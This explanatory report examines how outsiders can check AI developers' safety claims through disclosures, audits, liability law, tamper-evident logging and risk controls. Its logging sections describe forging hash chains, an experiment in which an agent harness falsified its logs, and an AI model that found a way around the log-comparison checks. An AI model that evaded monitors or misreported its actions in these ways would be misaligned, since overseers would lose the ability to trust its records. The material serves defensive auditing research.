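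Meeting a condition is usually a matter of degree, and how much is enough depends on what the reader will do with the claim. Doing especially well on one condition doesn't make up for failing another.

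## What does publishing information establish?

Most people who want to check the 99% claim have only the company's published documents to go on. Leading developers publish several kinds. A *model card* briefly describes a model and gives its intended uses, test results and known limits. A *system card* is longer and also covers the safeguards around the model and the tests the company ran before release. An *evaluation report* gives the results of particular tests and may be written by the developer or an outside group. A *safety framework* is a policy that sets out which dangers the company will test for, which results would cause concern and how the company will respond to them. Twelve leading companies published or updated a framework in 2025 (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026, *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims*).

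A framework shows what a company promised, but not whether the company kept the promise. A system card shows what the company claimed on a certain date. A reader can compare the card with last year's and notice that a test has disappeared, or compare it with an advertisement and notice that the figures conflict. The card cannot show that a test took place as described. Samadi's *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims* examines eight release documents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, and observes that the evidence that matters most for a decision may stay inside the company. Companies are also hard to compare because each chooses its own format. *AI System Disclosures* (2024), from the US government agency NTIA, quotes a commenter who called the lack of a standard reporting framework one of the greatest barriers to accountability.

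### Statements that nobody can check

In *Strategic Information Transmission*, the economists Crawford and Sobel (1982) modeled a better-informed speaker who has a stake in what the listener decides. They assumed that a statement has no direct effect on either party's payoff and that the listener cannot check it. They showed that the listener can learn less from the speaker as the two parties' interests move apart.

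A version of their main example fits AI quite well. Let a model's true safety be a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. Customers want to trust the model exactly as much as it deserves, while the company wants them to trust it by an extra amount *b*. If *b* is 0.1, the most informative arrangement has only two messages, "below 0.3" and "above 0.3". Customers who hear the first assume the middle of that range, 0.15, and those who hear the second assume 0.65. A company whose model is at exactly 0.3 would like a trust level of 0.4, which is equally far from both, so it has no reason to prefer either message. Companies below that point do better with the first message and companies above it with the second, so everyone tells the truth. With any finer set of messages, some companies would gain by exaggerating. The boundary lies at

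1/2 − 2*b*

and it reaches zero when *b* is 0.25. From there on, customers learn nothing at all.

A company that only wants to be trusted as much as possible is worse than any of these. If "99%" attracted more customers than "95%", every such company would print "99%". In *Don't Trust the Process*, Paris, Moon and Guo (2026) think that competing developers may be tempted to misrepresent how well their systems work, and that outsiders' limited access makes this easier.

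Real companies usually have some reason to be honest, since they hope to sell to the same customers again. Readers can also learn a lot from statements that hurt the company. If a system card reports that the model helped with a cyberattack in testing, the company had little motive to invent that. By contrast, the company would want people to believe the 99% figure whether or not it was true.

### Statements that anybody can check

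The result is different if customers can check what a company publishes. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, and Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, showed that customers can then also learn from what the company doesn't publish.

Suppose that five companies have models with true refusal rates of 99%, 97%, 95%, 93% and 91%. Customers know these five rates but not which company has which. Each company wants customers to assume a high rate, and it can either publish its true figure or say nothing. Publishing is free, and so is checking, so nobody publishes a false figure. If all five stay silent, customers assume the average, and the best companies have a reason to speak up:

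| Rates of the silent companies | Rate that customers assume | Who gains by publishing |
|---|---|---|
| 99, 97, 95, 93, 91 | 95 | the companies at 99 and 97 |
| 95, 93, 91 | 93 | the company at 95 |
| 93, 91 | 92 | the company at 93 |
| 91 | 91 | nobody |

Economists call this *unravelling*. Eventually every company except the one with the worst model publishes, without any law requiring it, and customers can infer from that company's silence exactly how bad its model is.

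For AI, the assumption that fails most plainly is that customers can check a company's figure for free. When they cannot check it, the company at 91% has no need to stay silent. It can publish "99%" just as the best company does, which is again the situation in Crawford and Sobel's model, where claims cannot be checked.

The theory also makes two smaller assumptions, that publishing has no drawbacks for a company and that every company knows its own rate. Publishing enough to make a figure checkable does have a drawback, because the test questions may help attackers and the methods may help rivals. If that is as bad for a company as losing 1.5 points of assumed refusal rate, the company at 93% will stay silent, since publishing would gain it only one point. Now suppose that half of all companies, good and bad alike, have never run the test. Customers cannot tell whether a silent company is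 hiding a bad result or has none. They would put its rate at about 94.1% on average, so companies that know they are at 93% or 91% gain by keeping quiet.

An omission is most informative when the missing item is easy to publish and every company has it. A system card without a model version number should worry a reader more than one without the test questions, because a company can have a good reason to withhold the questions.

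### How much can readers actually check?

Vishwarupe and colleagues list what a reader would need to check several kinds of safety claim. One of their examples, "Our model refuses 94% of harmful prompts" on a public test called HarmBench, is very close to the 99% claim. To check it, a reader needs the set of prompts, the rules for judging answers, the scoring scheme and the exact model version. They find that the company typically withholds the prompts and leaves out the instructions given to the people who rated the answers. They call the general pattern an "evidential inversion", meaning that the claims with the greatest consequences tend to be the hardest to reproduce. Anyone can rerun an ordinary image-recognition test, but a statement that a model poses low risk to critical infrastructure may come with almost no description of the method behind it.

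Three studies have tried to measure this. Chaudhury's *From Claim to Check*, written for the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, examined 61 claims from 16 public documents by 12 developers. It assessed whether a reader could validate each claim using only what the developer had released with it. It rated 21% of the claims as directly verifiable on a six-field rubric. The others failed mostly because the wording was ambiguous, the test was incompletely described, or readers had no access to the setting in which the test took place.

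That is about 13 claims out of 61. Even if the 61 were a random sample of all such claims, the true share could be anywhere from roughly 13% to 33%. Chaudhury designed the rubric and calls the audit a proof of concept.

Mahule, in *From Claims to Compliance*, analysed a larger set of 412 claims about safety, evaluation and alignment, taken from 68 model cards on Hugging Face and 24 reports from HELM, a Stanford testing project. Mahule used a three-point scale based on OECD policy to rate how well the documents supported each claim. Of all the claims, 38.1% were well supported, 20.1% were unsubstantiated, and about 42% fell in between. Among safety claims, 26.3% were well supported and 28.1% were unsubstantiated. Mahule gives a range of 33.5% to 42.8% for the 38.1% figure, but this accounts only for chance in which claims were sampled. It doesn't account for differences between graders, who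 might have drawn the line for "well supported" elsewhere.

Both papers have a single author, and neither abstract states who scored the claims or whether a second person checked the scores. The two headline percentages measure different things, since a claim can be well supported by a document that nobody outside the company can check. The gap between 21% and 38.1% therefore does not mean that the studies disagree.

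The third study, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, discloses more about its scoring. It covers eight voluntary commitments that 16 companies made in 2023 and 2024, such as testing for dangerous capabilities and protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Wang, Huang and colleagues turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and looked for answers in what the companies themselves had published by the end of 2024. The average score is given as 54% in the abstract and 53.3% in the results section. OpenAI scored highest, at 83.3%, and Apple lowest, at 13.3%. On the security of model weights, 11 of the 16 companies scored zero.

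Two of the researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and question and agreed on 363 (75.6%). They describe this as substantial agreement, though two people awarding points at random at the average rate would agree on about half. The whole team then discussed the disagreements. Many of these came from commitments whose wording readers can reasonably interpret in different ways, such as a promise to work on "advancing privacy".

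The 54% measures how much evidence companies had published, not the share of promises they kept, and that evidence is now two years old. A zero means only that the researchers found no sufficient public evidence. With one exception, the companies had not promised to publish any, and a company may have a good reason not to describe how it guards its weights. A point can also mean little. Fourteen companies got full scores for marking AI-generated sound and images, many because they made no models that generate either. Meta got the point for protecting children because of its work with child-protection groups, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse.

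*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) is a much larger survey, covering about 102,000 published test results for 5,816 models. It groups the results into 50,461 combinations of a model, a test and a scoring method, and 96.5% of these lack at least one basic setting needed to rerun the test. The missing setting is often the *temperature*, which controls how random a model's answers are. In 180 cases where both the developer and an outsider had reported results for the same model on the same test, the outsiders' entries included 16.6% of the basic settings on average, and the developers' entries included none.

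The database draws heavily on leaderboards and converted files, so it may miss a setting that a developer mentioned in a long report. But the survey shows why reruns matter. For 98.2% of model-test pairs, only one party had reported a result. Where several organisations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than the survey's 5% threshold in 94 of 181 cases. Reporting by the developer alone was much rarer for safety tests (0.8%) than for tests of AI agents (15.1%).

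### Would a legal duty to publish solve this?

Some governments have begun to make companies publish more. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studied rules about training data and found three gaps between what lawmakers want from such rules and what they get.

They call the first the *specification gap*, in which the law asks for information that cannot serve its purpose. California's AB 2013 requires developers of generative AI to post a summary of their training data, including whether it contains personal information. A person cannot tell from a "yes" whether a model was trained on their own medical blog. To find out, they would need to ask about that particular document, and no current policy gives them the right to do so.

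There is an *enforcement gap* when nobody makes sure that companies publish what they must, or that what they publish is true. AI policy often borrows the idea of the nutrition label, so Shen and colleagues looked at how well American food labels have worked. In 1994 the Food and Drug Administration found in random samples that 48% of products misstated their vitamin A and C content. The FDA and the Department of Agriculture later stopped checking labels by random sampling, and between 1998 and 2008 the FDA obtained only two court injunctions against misleading labels. AB 2013 names no agency to enforce it. The state law that would probably apply limits the penalty for a vague answer to $2,500 per violation, while a developer that admits to using copyrighted books may attract a far more expensive lawsuit.

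Some required statements are too general for anyone to verify using the model alone. AB 2013 requires disclosure of the approximate number of items in the training data and whether any are under copyright. An outsider cannot settle either point by questioning the model and would need to inspect the data itself. A model may have trained on a novel and never reproduce a sentence of it. It may also produce, word for word, a passage that was not in its training data.

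Even a true and complete disclosure may change nothing, a problem called the *impact gap*. American home buyers can face 50 disclosure forms, and the forms have not stopped predatory lending. To act on a disclosure, customers also need a better product to switch to, and there may be none if every good model trained on similar material. Companies can also comply with a rule without serving its purpose. After a US law required labels to declare sesame, more foods listed it, because over-reporting an allergen carries less risk of a penalty than omitting it. An AI developer could similarly protect itself with a phrase like "publicly available online content".

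Refusal rates are easier to check than training data in one way, because anyone with an account can send requests to the service. But a law that only required companies to publish "the refusal rate for cyberattacks" would have the same specification gap, because each company could choose its own questions. A customer comparing rates of 99% and 97% might then pick the worse model.

### Openness and the ability to judge

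The philosopher Onora O'Neill objected more generally, in the 2002 Reith Lectures, *A Question of Trust*, that openness removes secrecy but not necessarily deception, which is what damages trust. People who know that everything they write will become public may write less, or write less truthfully. In *Transparency and the Ethics of Communication* (2006), O'Neill argued that an organisation can be perfectly transparent without communicating anything, because transparency only requires putting material where others could find it. To place trust well, readers must also be able to understand the material and assess whether it is true.

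Reading a 200-page system card may not help customers much in judging claims about an AI system. Most customers won't understand much of it, and even an expert cannot assess a refusal rate without seeing the questions the model was asked. Extra pages can also make a missing detail harder to notice. But journalists and researchers can read the card for customers, as they do with company accounts, provided that it contains information they can assess.

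*Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll et al., 2017) argues on legal and technical grounds that publishing a computer program's source code is neither necessary nor sufficient for holding anyone to account. The paper discusses programs that make decisions on matters such as visas and tax audits, whose code many people had proposed that governments publish. It argues that publishing the code may expose private data or help people cheat the system, and that even experts often cannot tell from code alone how a program will behave.

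The code also doesn't show what happened on a particular day. In a visa lottery, an example from Kroll and colleagues, the published program may draw winners fairly, but an official could run it repeatedly until a friend wins, or run a different program. Similarly, when an AI company publishes its testing code, readers can see how the company would have counted refusals, but not how many times it ran the test or which model it used. Kroll and colleagues wanted systems to be designed from the start to produce evidence that they followed the rules, partly through cryptographic methods that keep the code secret.

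### Publishing enough to rerun the test

These objections are much weaker when a company publishes everything that went into the result. If the company with the 99% claim released the model weights, all 10,000 test requests, the filters and standing instructions, and the scoring code, anyone with enough computing power could rerun the test. If the company had counted 9,920 refusals and several outsiders got about the same number, readers would no longer have to trust the company about what that test shows. Outsiders could also change the test, for instance by translating the requests into Welsh.

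Such a release would be good evidence even before anyone reran anything. A company that invented its figure would be foolish to publish what others need to expose it, so a full release is much more likely if the figure is true. The unravelling argument applies again here because its main assumption now holds.

Even a full release does not show that the public service runs the released model or will keep running it. Releasing the weights also creates a new problem for this particular claim, because people who have them can remove the safeguards and run the model themselves. The test would be easy to verify, but people would then be wrong to think that nobody has an unguarded version.

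Companies that keep their weights private can publish only the test requests, which outsiders can then send to the service. But once the requests are public, the company can train its next model to refuse those specific requests, and the score will be weaker evidence of how the model handles others. One compromise is to publish each set after its last use and write new requests for the next model, though attackers may still learn something from the old ones.

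Vishwarupe and colleagues suggest a rule for material that is too dangerous to publish. They wrote it for papers at NeurIPS, a large AI conference, but companies could follow it too. Researchers would publish by default, but if publication would create a serious risk, independent reviewers would see the material in confidence. If even that were too dangerous, the researchers would have to claim less, and could not use the hidden result to argue that a model is safe enough to release. Under this rule, a company that refused to show its test to anybody could mention that it had run one, but could not use it to support a "99%" claim. The rule would matter in practice. When Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, outside bodies evaluated the model, but key sections of the risk report remained redacted.

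### What a false statement can cost

A company may hesitate to lie if a court could punish it later, even when outsiders cannot check the statement today. California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, applies this idea to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), these developers must not make a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage it. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million also must not make such a statement about whether they follow their own safety framework. These larger developers must publish summaries of their risk assessments, which they can do in a system card.

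The ban does not cover statements that a company made in good faith and that were reasonable under the circumstances. An honest company with a mediocre test may therefore be safe from prosecution even if its figure is wrong. So the ban gives readers some reason to think that a company believes its statement, but much less reason to think that the statement is true. Companies may also redact trade secrets and security details. They must keep the original for five years and, as far as the reasons for secrecy allow, describe and justify what they removed.

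Only the Attorney General can sue for the penalty, which applies to the large developers and is at most $1 million per violation. That is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue for any company big enough to face it. According to an analysis for the California Assembly, late amendments added the good-faith exception and lowered the maximum from $10 million.

The 99% claim may well fall outside the ban on false statements about catastrophic risk. The act uses that term for incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve a model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, escaping its developer's or user's control, or committing a cyberattack or serious crime with no meaningful human oversight. A model that helps a human hacker rob a bank does none of these things. The ban on false statements about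 a framework might still apply if the company promised this safeguard in its framework and cited the 99% figure to show that it had kept the promise.

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting the law into practice, describes the idea as trusting companies to disclose while government bodies verify their claims. It adds that California still needs to strengthen its capacity for evaluation. The act gives no agency the routine job of rerunning a company's tests, but it does protect employees who work on serious safety risks if they report a violation. This protection may matter more than the fine, because the engineers who ran a test know if the company ran it five times and published the best result, while an outsider has little chance of finding out.

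Other laws apply more broadly. The law firm Cooley (2026) warns that a company whose AI disclosures don't match its statements to investors and customers may face claims under securities, fraud or consumer protection law, as well as the new AI laws. A customer who bought the service because of a false 99% might have a claim under one of these laws even if SB 53 does not apply. According to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), New York and Illinois have also enacted transparency laws for the most powerful models. These state laws may not last, because a draft US Senate bill would override state AI laws (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026).

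Liability may also make companies vaguer. A prosecutor can use a company's own records to try to prove that "99%" was false. A claim like "We have strong safeguards against cyber misuse" is much safer for the company to publish. Ambiguous wording was already among the main reasons claims failed Chaudhury's check.

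## What does keeping logs establish?

Developers write a system card after testing, knowing that outsiders will read it. Software writes a log while the system runs, before anybody knows which entries will matter. A prosecutor or customer who doubts a company's statement will therefore want to see its logs. But the company usually runs the software that writes them.

Logs matter most for AI agents, which pay bills, delete files and send emails, often with nobody watching.

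### What is in an agent's log?

A *harness* is the program that connects an agent's model to its tools. When the model issues a command to send an email, the harness sends the email and normally also writes the log.

Kuehlewind and Birkholz (2026), in *An Architecture for Auditing AI Agent Delegation and Interactions*, propose four kinds of record, covering conversations with the user, actions, tasks that one agent hands to another, and changes in what the agent may do. Their sample action record, for a calendar entry, contains the time, the agent, the user it acted for, the service it called, the operation, and the permission in force. It also contains the number of the conversation that led to the action, so an investigator can trace the calendar entry back to the user's request.

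*AI-Auth* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026), a draft from the IETF, the body that writes the internet's technical standards, sets a minimum of seven items for logs to record, including the agent's identity, the tool, the requested action and whether the agent had permission. An IETF working group has since adopted and renamed the draft. Zhao and colleagues point out that the seven items leave out the details that determine an action's effect. A log with all seven could show only that the agent had permission to send an email at 15:40, not who received it.

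### How a hash chain reveals changes

An ordinary log is a file, and anyone with the right access can edit it. To make edits detectable, engineers use a *hash*, a short fingerprint that a program calculates from data. The same data always gives the same hash, and with a good method nobody knows how to find different data that gives the same one. In a *hash chain*, each entry's hash also depends on the hash before it:

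hash of entry *n* = H(hash of entry *n* − 1, *n*, content of entry *n*)

*aiAuthZ* (2026), a system that decides what agents may do, builds its log this way with SHA-256, a standard hash method. SHA-256 is too laborious to calculate by hand, so here is a toy version. Let a = 1, b = 2 and so on, and add up the letters of the entry. "Refused" comes to 78 and "helped" to 50. The toy hash is three times the previous hash, plus the entry's number, plus the letters, and we keep only the last three digits. Suppose that a service logs three answers to requests for help with hacking:

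| Entry | Content | Calculation | Hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | refused | 3 × 0 + 1 + 78 | 79 |
| 2 | helped | 3 × 79 + 2 + 50 | 289 |
| 3 | refused | 3 × 289 + 3 + 78 | 948 |

An employee now changes the second entry to "refused". Its hash should then be 3 × 79 + 2 + 78 = 317, but the log still has 289, so anyone who repeats the calculation will notice. The employee can replace 289 with 317, but then the third hash should be 3 × 317 + 3 + 78 = 1,032, which we shorten to 32, and the log still has 948. To hide the change, the employee has to recalculate every later hash as well. A program can do this in moments, and the forged chain of 79, 317 and 32 will pass every check.

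The forgery fails if somebody outside the company has a copy of the last hash. If the company sent 948 to an outsider that evening, it cannot later pass off a chain whose third hash is 32. Engineers call this copy a *checkpoint*. *BioFirewall* (2026), which describes a biosecurity screening system for AI agents, explains that a checkpoint should also include the number of entries. If the company deletes the third entry, the first two still form a valid chain, and without a checkpoint this looks the same as a log that never had a third entry.

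The outsider can be a timestamping service, another company or a public blockchain. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026), which proposes using a blockchain, notes that a log the operator controls may reveal tampering but still requires the reader to trust the operator. In Crosby and Wallach's *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, auditors repeatedly challenge the log's keeper to prove that old entries are still there and that the current log is consistent with earlier versions. The frequency of checkpoints also matters, because a company that sends one a day has up to a day to rewrite an embarrassing entry.

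A digital *signature* shows who vouched for an entry. Only the holder of a secret key can make the signature, but anyone can check it. This helps against an intruder who doesn't have the key, but not against the company, which has the key and can use it to sign a forged chain.

Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026) found in *Auditable Agents* that checking each action before it ran and keeping a tamper-evident record of it added a median delay of only 8.3 milliseconds.

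Secure logs protect only entries that already exist. *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics* (Schneier and Kelsey, 1999) describes how to protect entries that a machine made before an attacker captured it. In an email that Travis H. quotes in *Interesting bit of a quote* (2006), Kelsey later added that such logs only work if the machine is honest when it writes them. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), a logging system for agents, makes the same reservation and lists completeness as a non-goal. It guarantees that nobody has altered the recorded events, but not that every event reached the recorder.

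Numbering the entries can reveal some missing records. *Article 12 and the difference between a log and evidence*, a post by the developer of a logging tool, gives the example of an agent that acts three times and leaves records numbered 0 and 2. A checker can report that number 1 is missing. But this catches only missing entries that had been given a number. If the software never numbered the second action, the log will contain 0 and 1 and look complete.

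### An experiment with false logs

In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when a harness writes a false log. They added a hash chain to the log of aider, a harness for programming tasks, and altered aider to falsify that log as it ran. In 14 runs it left out a reply from the model, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model had never written. The hash chain correctly passed its check in all 28 runs, since nobody had changed the entries after aider wrote them.

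The researchers also kept a second log outside the harness. To do its work, a harness has to communicate with the model and has to start programs and change files, so they recorded events at those two points. They then compared the two logs. The harness had omitted anything that appeared only in the outside log, and had invented or changed anything that appeared only in its own. This comparison exposed all 28 falsehoods.

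That was the easiest of their tests, because they knew what they had falsified. Even if the 28 runs had been a random sample of false logs, a perfect score would be compatible with a true detection rate of about 90%. In a harder test, they fixed all the comparison rules in advance, then collected 84 logs from runs with another company's model and made altered copies of 66 of them. The comparison flagged 64 of the 66 altered copies and none of the 84 originals.

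The gaps it found in some of the original logs were real. In 19 of its 28 runs, SWE-agent, a widely used harness, had failed to log actions that the model requested, although nobody had tampered with it. When the model requested several actions at once, SWE-agent rejected the whole reply and logged neither the reply nor the rejection. The resulting logs looked complete, so a company can hand over an incomplete log in good faith.

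Reading a log carefully is a much less reliable way to detect alterations than comparing it with a second log. Dai and colleagues gave altered and unaltered logs to AI models and to 20 people. The best model flagged 49% of the altered logs and 5% of the unaltered ones. Three people read each log, and their majority votes flagged 37% of the altered logs and 10% of the unaltered ones. Dai and colleagues also examined 16 agent frameworks, and none kept a record that an outsider could check without trusting the framework's own software.

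An outside log also has weaknesses. In one variant, the researchers changed a failed test result to a pass before it reached either the model or the harness's log, so the record of the model's traffic showed the same false pass. Only the record of what the computer had run revealed the change, which it did in all 11 runs where there was a failure to hide. In another test, an AI model that knew the comparison rules found a way around them. A small fix stopped all 50 of its attempts in the next round but also caused false alarms on 2 of 21 honest logs from one harness.

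The operator of the outside log might also cheat. For the 84 runs, the researchers obtained the model provider's own copies of all 708 calls to the model, which an operator could not have altered. The copies matched the outside log exactly. The runs covered 14 programming tasks of at most seven minutes each, so it is uncertain how well the comparison would work on an agent that runs for weeks.

### One claim in five states of evidence

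A second log also changes what an auditor can conclude about a claim. Zhao and colleagues illustrate this with a case they constructed for teaching, in which a firm's agent emails documents.

The firm claims that "a person approves every external email". In its narrowed form, the claim covers emails with attachments that the agent sent outside the firm in March 2026. The firm's policy requires each of these emails to have a *grant*, a permission that names the recipient and the exact attachment. A signed-in person must approve the grant before the email goes out. Three programs keep records: the agent, the authorization server that issues grants, and the mail gateway that every external email must pass through.

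Suppose first that the auditor has only the agent's settings. These show that the agent can email any address, although its task involves only one outside lawyer, and that the firm has switched on an approval step. This is useful, but the settings don't show what the agent sent in March, so the auditor can't determine from them whether the claim is true.

Next, the auditor gets all three records for an email of 4 March. The server logged a person's approval at 10:02:11, the agent logged the email at 10:02:14, and the gateway logged its delivery at 10:02:15. The recipient and the attachment's hash match in all three records. This email complied with the policy, but the auditor still has to check every other email in March the same way before the claim is supported.

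On 6 March the agent sent a document to a press address. The agent's log contains a confirmation from the chat window, under a user's account, but no grant. The authorization server's log, which is complete for that period, has no matching grant either. The user may well have wanted to send the email, but the policy required a grant, so this one email contradicts the claim.

For a third email, the agent's entry lists no grant and lacks the identifier that would link it to the other records. The firm lost the server's log for that hour when it moved its storage. No surviving record shows a grant, but the lost log may have contained one, so it is undecidable whether the email was a violation.

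In the last state, the agent's log has a valid hash chain and valid signatures. It contains three external emails with attachments, while the gateway's log has four from the agent's account. The agent may have sent the extra email by a route it doesn't log, or the log may have dropped an entry. A person may also have used the agent's account, in which case the claim does not cover the email. Until some record shows who sent it, the verdict on that email is undecidable too.

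### Three conditions for supporting a claim

Zhao and colleagues use cases like this to derive three conditions that evidence must meet to support a claim that every action followed a policy.

The first requirement is that something other than the agent records its actions. Suppose a person approved every email in the agent's March log, but the agent also sent an unapproved email and left it out. The agent's log would be the same if it had never sent that email, so, by the lemma about identical records, the log can't by itself support the claim that a person approved every email. The gateway's log would differ because it would include the unapproved email.

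The record also has to tie each approval to the details of the action. If it shows only that a person approved "an email" at 15:40, it would look the same whether that person had seen the lawyer's address or the newspaper's. Even a fully detailed approval does not show what the person understood. People don't have to approve every email separately, because one grant can list several documents for one recipient. Zhao and colleagues warn that approving actions one at a time may encourage people to trust the machine too readily.

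The third condition is to check separately that nobody has altered the entries (integrity) and that none are missing (completeness). Signatures, hash chains and outside checkpoints on the agent's own entries establish only integrity, because an email the agent didn't log has no entry to sign. This condition largely follows from the first, but it needs stating separately because vendors offer signed logs as if they were full audit trails.

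The proofs depend on a simplified model in which the independent writer accurately records everything that passes through it and the agent's team cannot alter that record. In this model, when the server logs an approval from somebody's account, the account's owner gave it, and an agent's log may omit actions but never contains invented ones. The false sentences in Dai and colleagues' experiment show why a sceptic might not accept the last assumption, and why it is safer to compare the logs in both directions.

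Whether the records count as independent depends on who is checking them. In the email case, other teams at the same firm run the authorization server and the gateway. That may be enough for a manager who wants to know whether the agent follows the rules, but not for a regulator who suspects the firm itself, because all three records come from that firm.

Meeting all three conditions is not always enough. If the agent can upload a document to a website, it can send it out of the firm without going through the mail gateway. Kuehlewind and Birkholz similarly concede that their architecture does not solve the problem of an outside service that refuses to record what happened, or of operators who all collude.

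### What the law requires

The EU AI Act's *Article 12* requires high-risk AI systems to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" over their lifetime. The systems must be able to record events relevant to identifying risks and substantial modifications, monitoring the system after it goes on the market, and monitoring its operation by the organisations that use it. The article sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd: the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input that produced a match, and the identity of the people who checked the result.

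The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, postponed these duties from August 2026 because the technical standards and the national authorities were not ready, though many web pages still give the old date. The duties now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses in Annex III of the act, such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in the products in Annex I, such as toys and medical devices. Systems already on the market by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A general chatbot like the one in the 99% claim may not count as high-risk.

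Except for biometric identification, Article 12 does not specify which events a company must log or in how much detail. It also doesn't specify who should write the log, or mention hash chains or a second record. A company could apparently satisfy the article's wording with a log that it alone writes and can edit. The developer of the logging tool argues in the post about Article 12 that the act actually requires records that a stranger can check. That would be a good rule, but little in the text supports this reading.

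Technical standards may fill some of the gaps. According to *EU AI Act* (2025), an article by the German engineering association VDE, the draft international standard ISO/IEC 24970 requires logs to include errors, how the system handled them, and interventions by people, but does not impose a fixed format. Smith (2026), in *Two standards, one architecture*, reported in June that neither this standard nor its European companion was final. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, a paper for the 2026 ICML conference, finds that the usual logs of inputs, outputs and errors are insufficient when people and AI systems work together, because many serious failures come from unclear roles or nominal oversight. Zhao and colleagues want official guidance to require a named second writer for every class of consequential action, and routine comparison of the two writers' records.

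### What logs are good for

Even a log with a single writer is very useful after something has gone wrong. Dai and colleagues tested whether three AI models could identify the fault an agent had been dealing with. The models succeeded in 91%, 81% and 74% of runs when given the agent's log, but none succeeded in more than 17% when given only the finished code. A company investigating its own accident has good reason to want an accurate log, so its honesty is less of a worry here. Nian and colleagues found that investigators can recover some of the information about who was responsible even when the ordinary logs are missing.

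Logs can also refute a claim, since a company will struggle to explain away a failure recorded in its own log. Hash chains and checkpoints help most here. A company has little reason to falsify an entry before anyone complains about it, and by the time someone does, an outsider already has the checkpoint, so the company can't change "helped" to "refused" without being detected.

For a log to support a company's claim, someone else must also keep a record. Suppose the company publishes a log of 40,000 requests for help with cyberattacks in October, of which its service answered 280 and refused the rest. That is a refusal rate of 99.3%, but the company may have left out some of the requests the service answered. Each user has a copy of their own conversations, but nobody has a copy of everyone's. An outside laboratory could send its own requests from ordinary accounts, record them, and then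 check whether they appear in the company's log.

If the model helped with ten of the laboratory's requests and all ten appear correctly in the log, then at 95% confidence up to about 26% of all failures could still be missing. Even then, there would have been only about 378 failures in total, and the refusal rate would still be just above 99%. The laboratory could therefore support the claim about October with a fairly small test of the log. This works only if the company couldn't recognise the laboratory's accounts and didn't pad the log with invented refusals. Somebody independent would also have to read the logged answers, since the company might have labelled some half-answers as refusals.

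### The privacy cost of a second record

A second record is another place private information can leak from. Kuehlewind and Birkholz note that records of agents often contain personal data and business secrets, in what users type and in the documents the agent handles. In one set of Dai and colleagues' runs, the outside log needed to hold 1.08 times as much data as the logs it checked, so it was effectively a second copy. The identifiers that link records across services also let someone follow one person from a calendar to a bank to a pharmacy.

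The usual remedy is to give the second writer less information. It can store a hash of each conversation while the text stays elsewhere, or encrypt the text so that only a particular auditor can read it. Kuehlewind and Birkholz also suggest using a different identifier for each service. Someone who suspects that a message was "yes" can check by hashing "yes" and comparing the results, but adding a secret random number to each message before hashing prevents this. A public register of hashes still reveals that a conversation took place at a certain time.

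Removing an entry from a hash chain breaks the chain, so *aiAuthZ* calculates the chain from hashes of the private content. The operator can then erase the content after a set period and keep the entry, and the chain still passes its check. The entry still records that a decision took place and what it was.

How much private information a check exposes depends on the claim. Zhao and colleagues recommend that the second record keep only the fields the decision rule needs. For the email policy, those are the sender, the recipient, the time and the attachment's hash, so the auditor never has to open a document. A refusal rate is harder to check privately, because someone has to read the user's request and the model's answer to know whether it refused. Checking October's real traffic would mean showing users' conversations to outsiders, including those of people who only wanted to protect their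 own networks. A laboratory can avoid most of this by sending its own requests, but its result then applies to those requests, and users may ask for different things.

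## What do a developer's own risk controls establish?

Developers use risk controls, such as a policy, a review board or a filter, to stop a system from doing harm. A company will probably mention these controls if people doubt its 99% claim. The controls may well make the claim more likely to be true, but an outsider usually learns only that they exist.

### The main kinds of control

A *capability threshold* is a level of ability at which a developer has decided a model needs extra protection. Google builds its safety framework around thresholds it calls Critical Capability Levels. A company might set a threshold at the point where a model can break into a well-defended network without expert help. Testers checking whether a new model has reached it have to draw out the model's full ability, since a model that fails at first may succeed with better tools or instructions.

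A release gate connects the test results to a decision. Google's framework, as quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), allows external and large-scale internal deployment only after "the appropriate governance function" has found the safety case adequate for each level the model has reached. A *safety case* is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. This review is internal, because the reviewers work for Google.

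Safety filters act while the service is running, and are often second, smaller models that read requests and answers and block some of them. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) lists such safeguards alongside safety training, monitoring after launch, action against users' accounts and a trusted-access programme. Trusted-access programmes usually give vetted customers, such as network defenders, abilities that the public doesn't get. They are a common reason for having a version with fewer safeguards.

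Article 9 of the EU AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to identify foreseeable risks, estimate how serious they are under normal use and foreseeable misuse, take measures against them, and judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The provider must repeat this throughout the system's life and test the system against metrics and thresholds set beforehand. The provider may often check its own compliance. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues, 2025) describes the act's two routes for assessing compliance, internal control by the provider and assessment by an outside "notified body".

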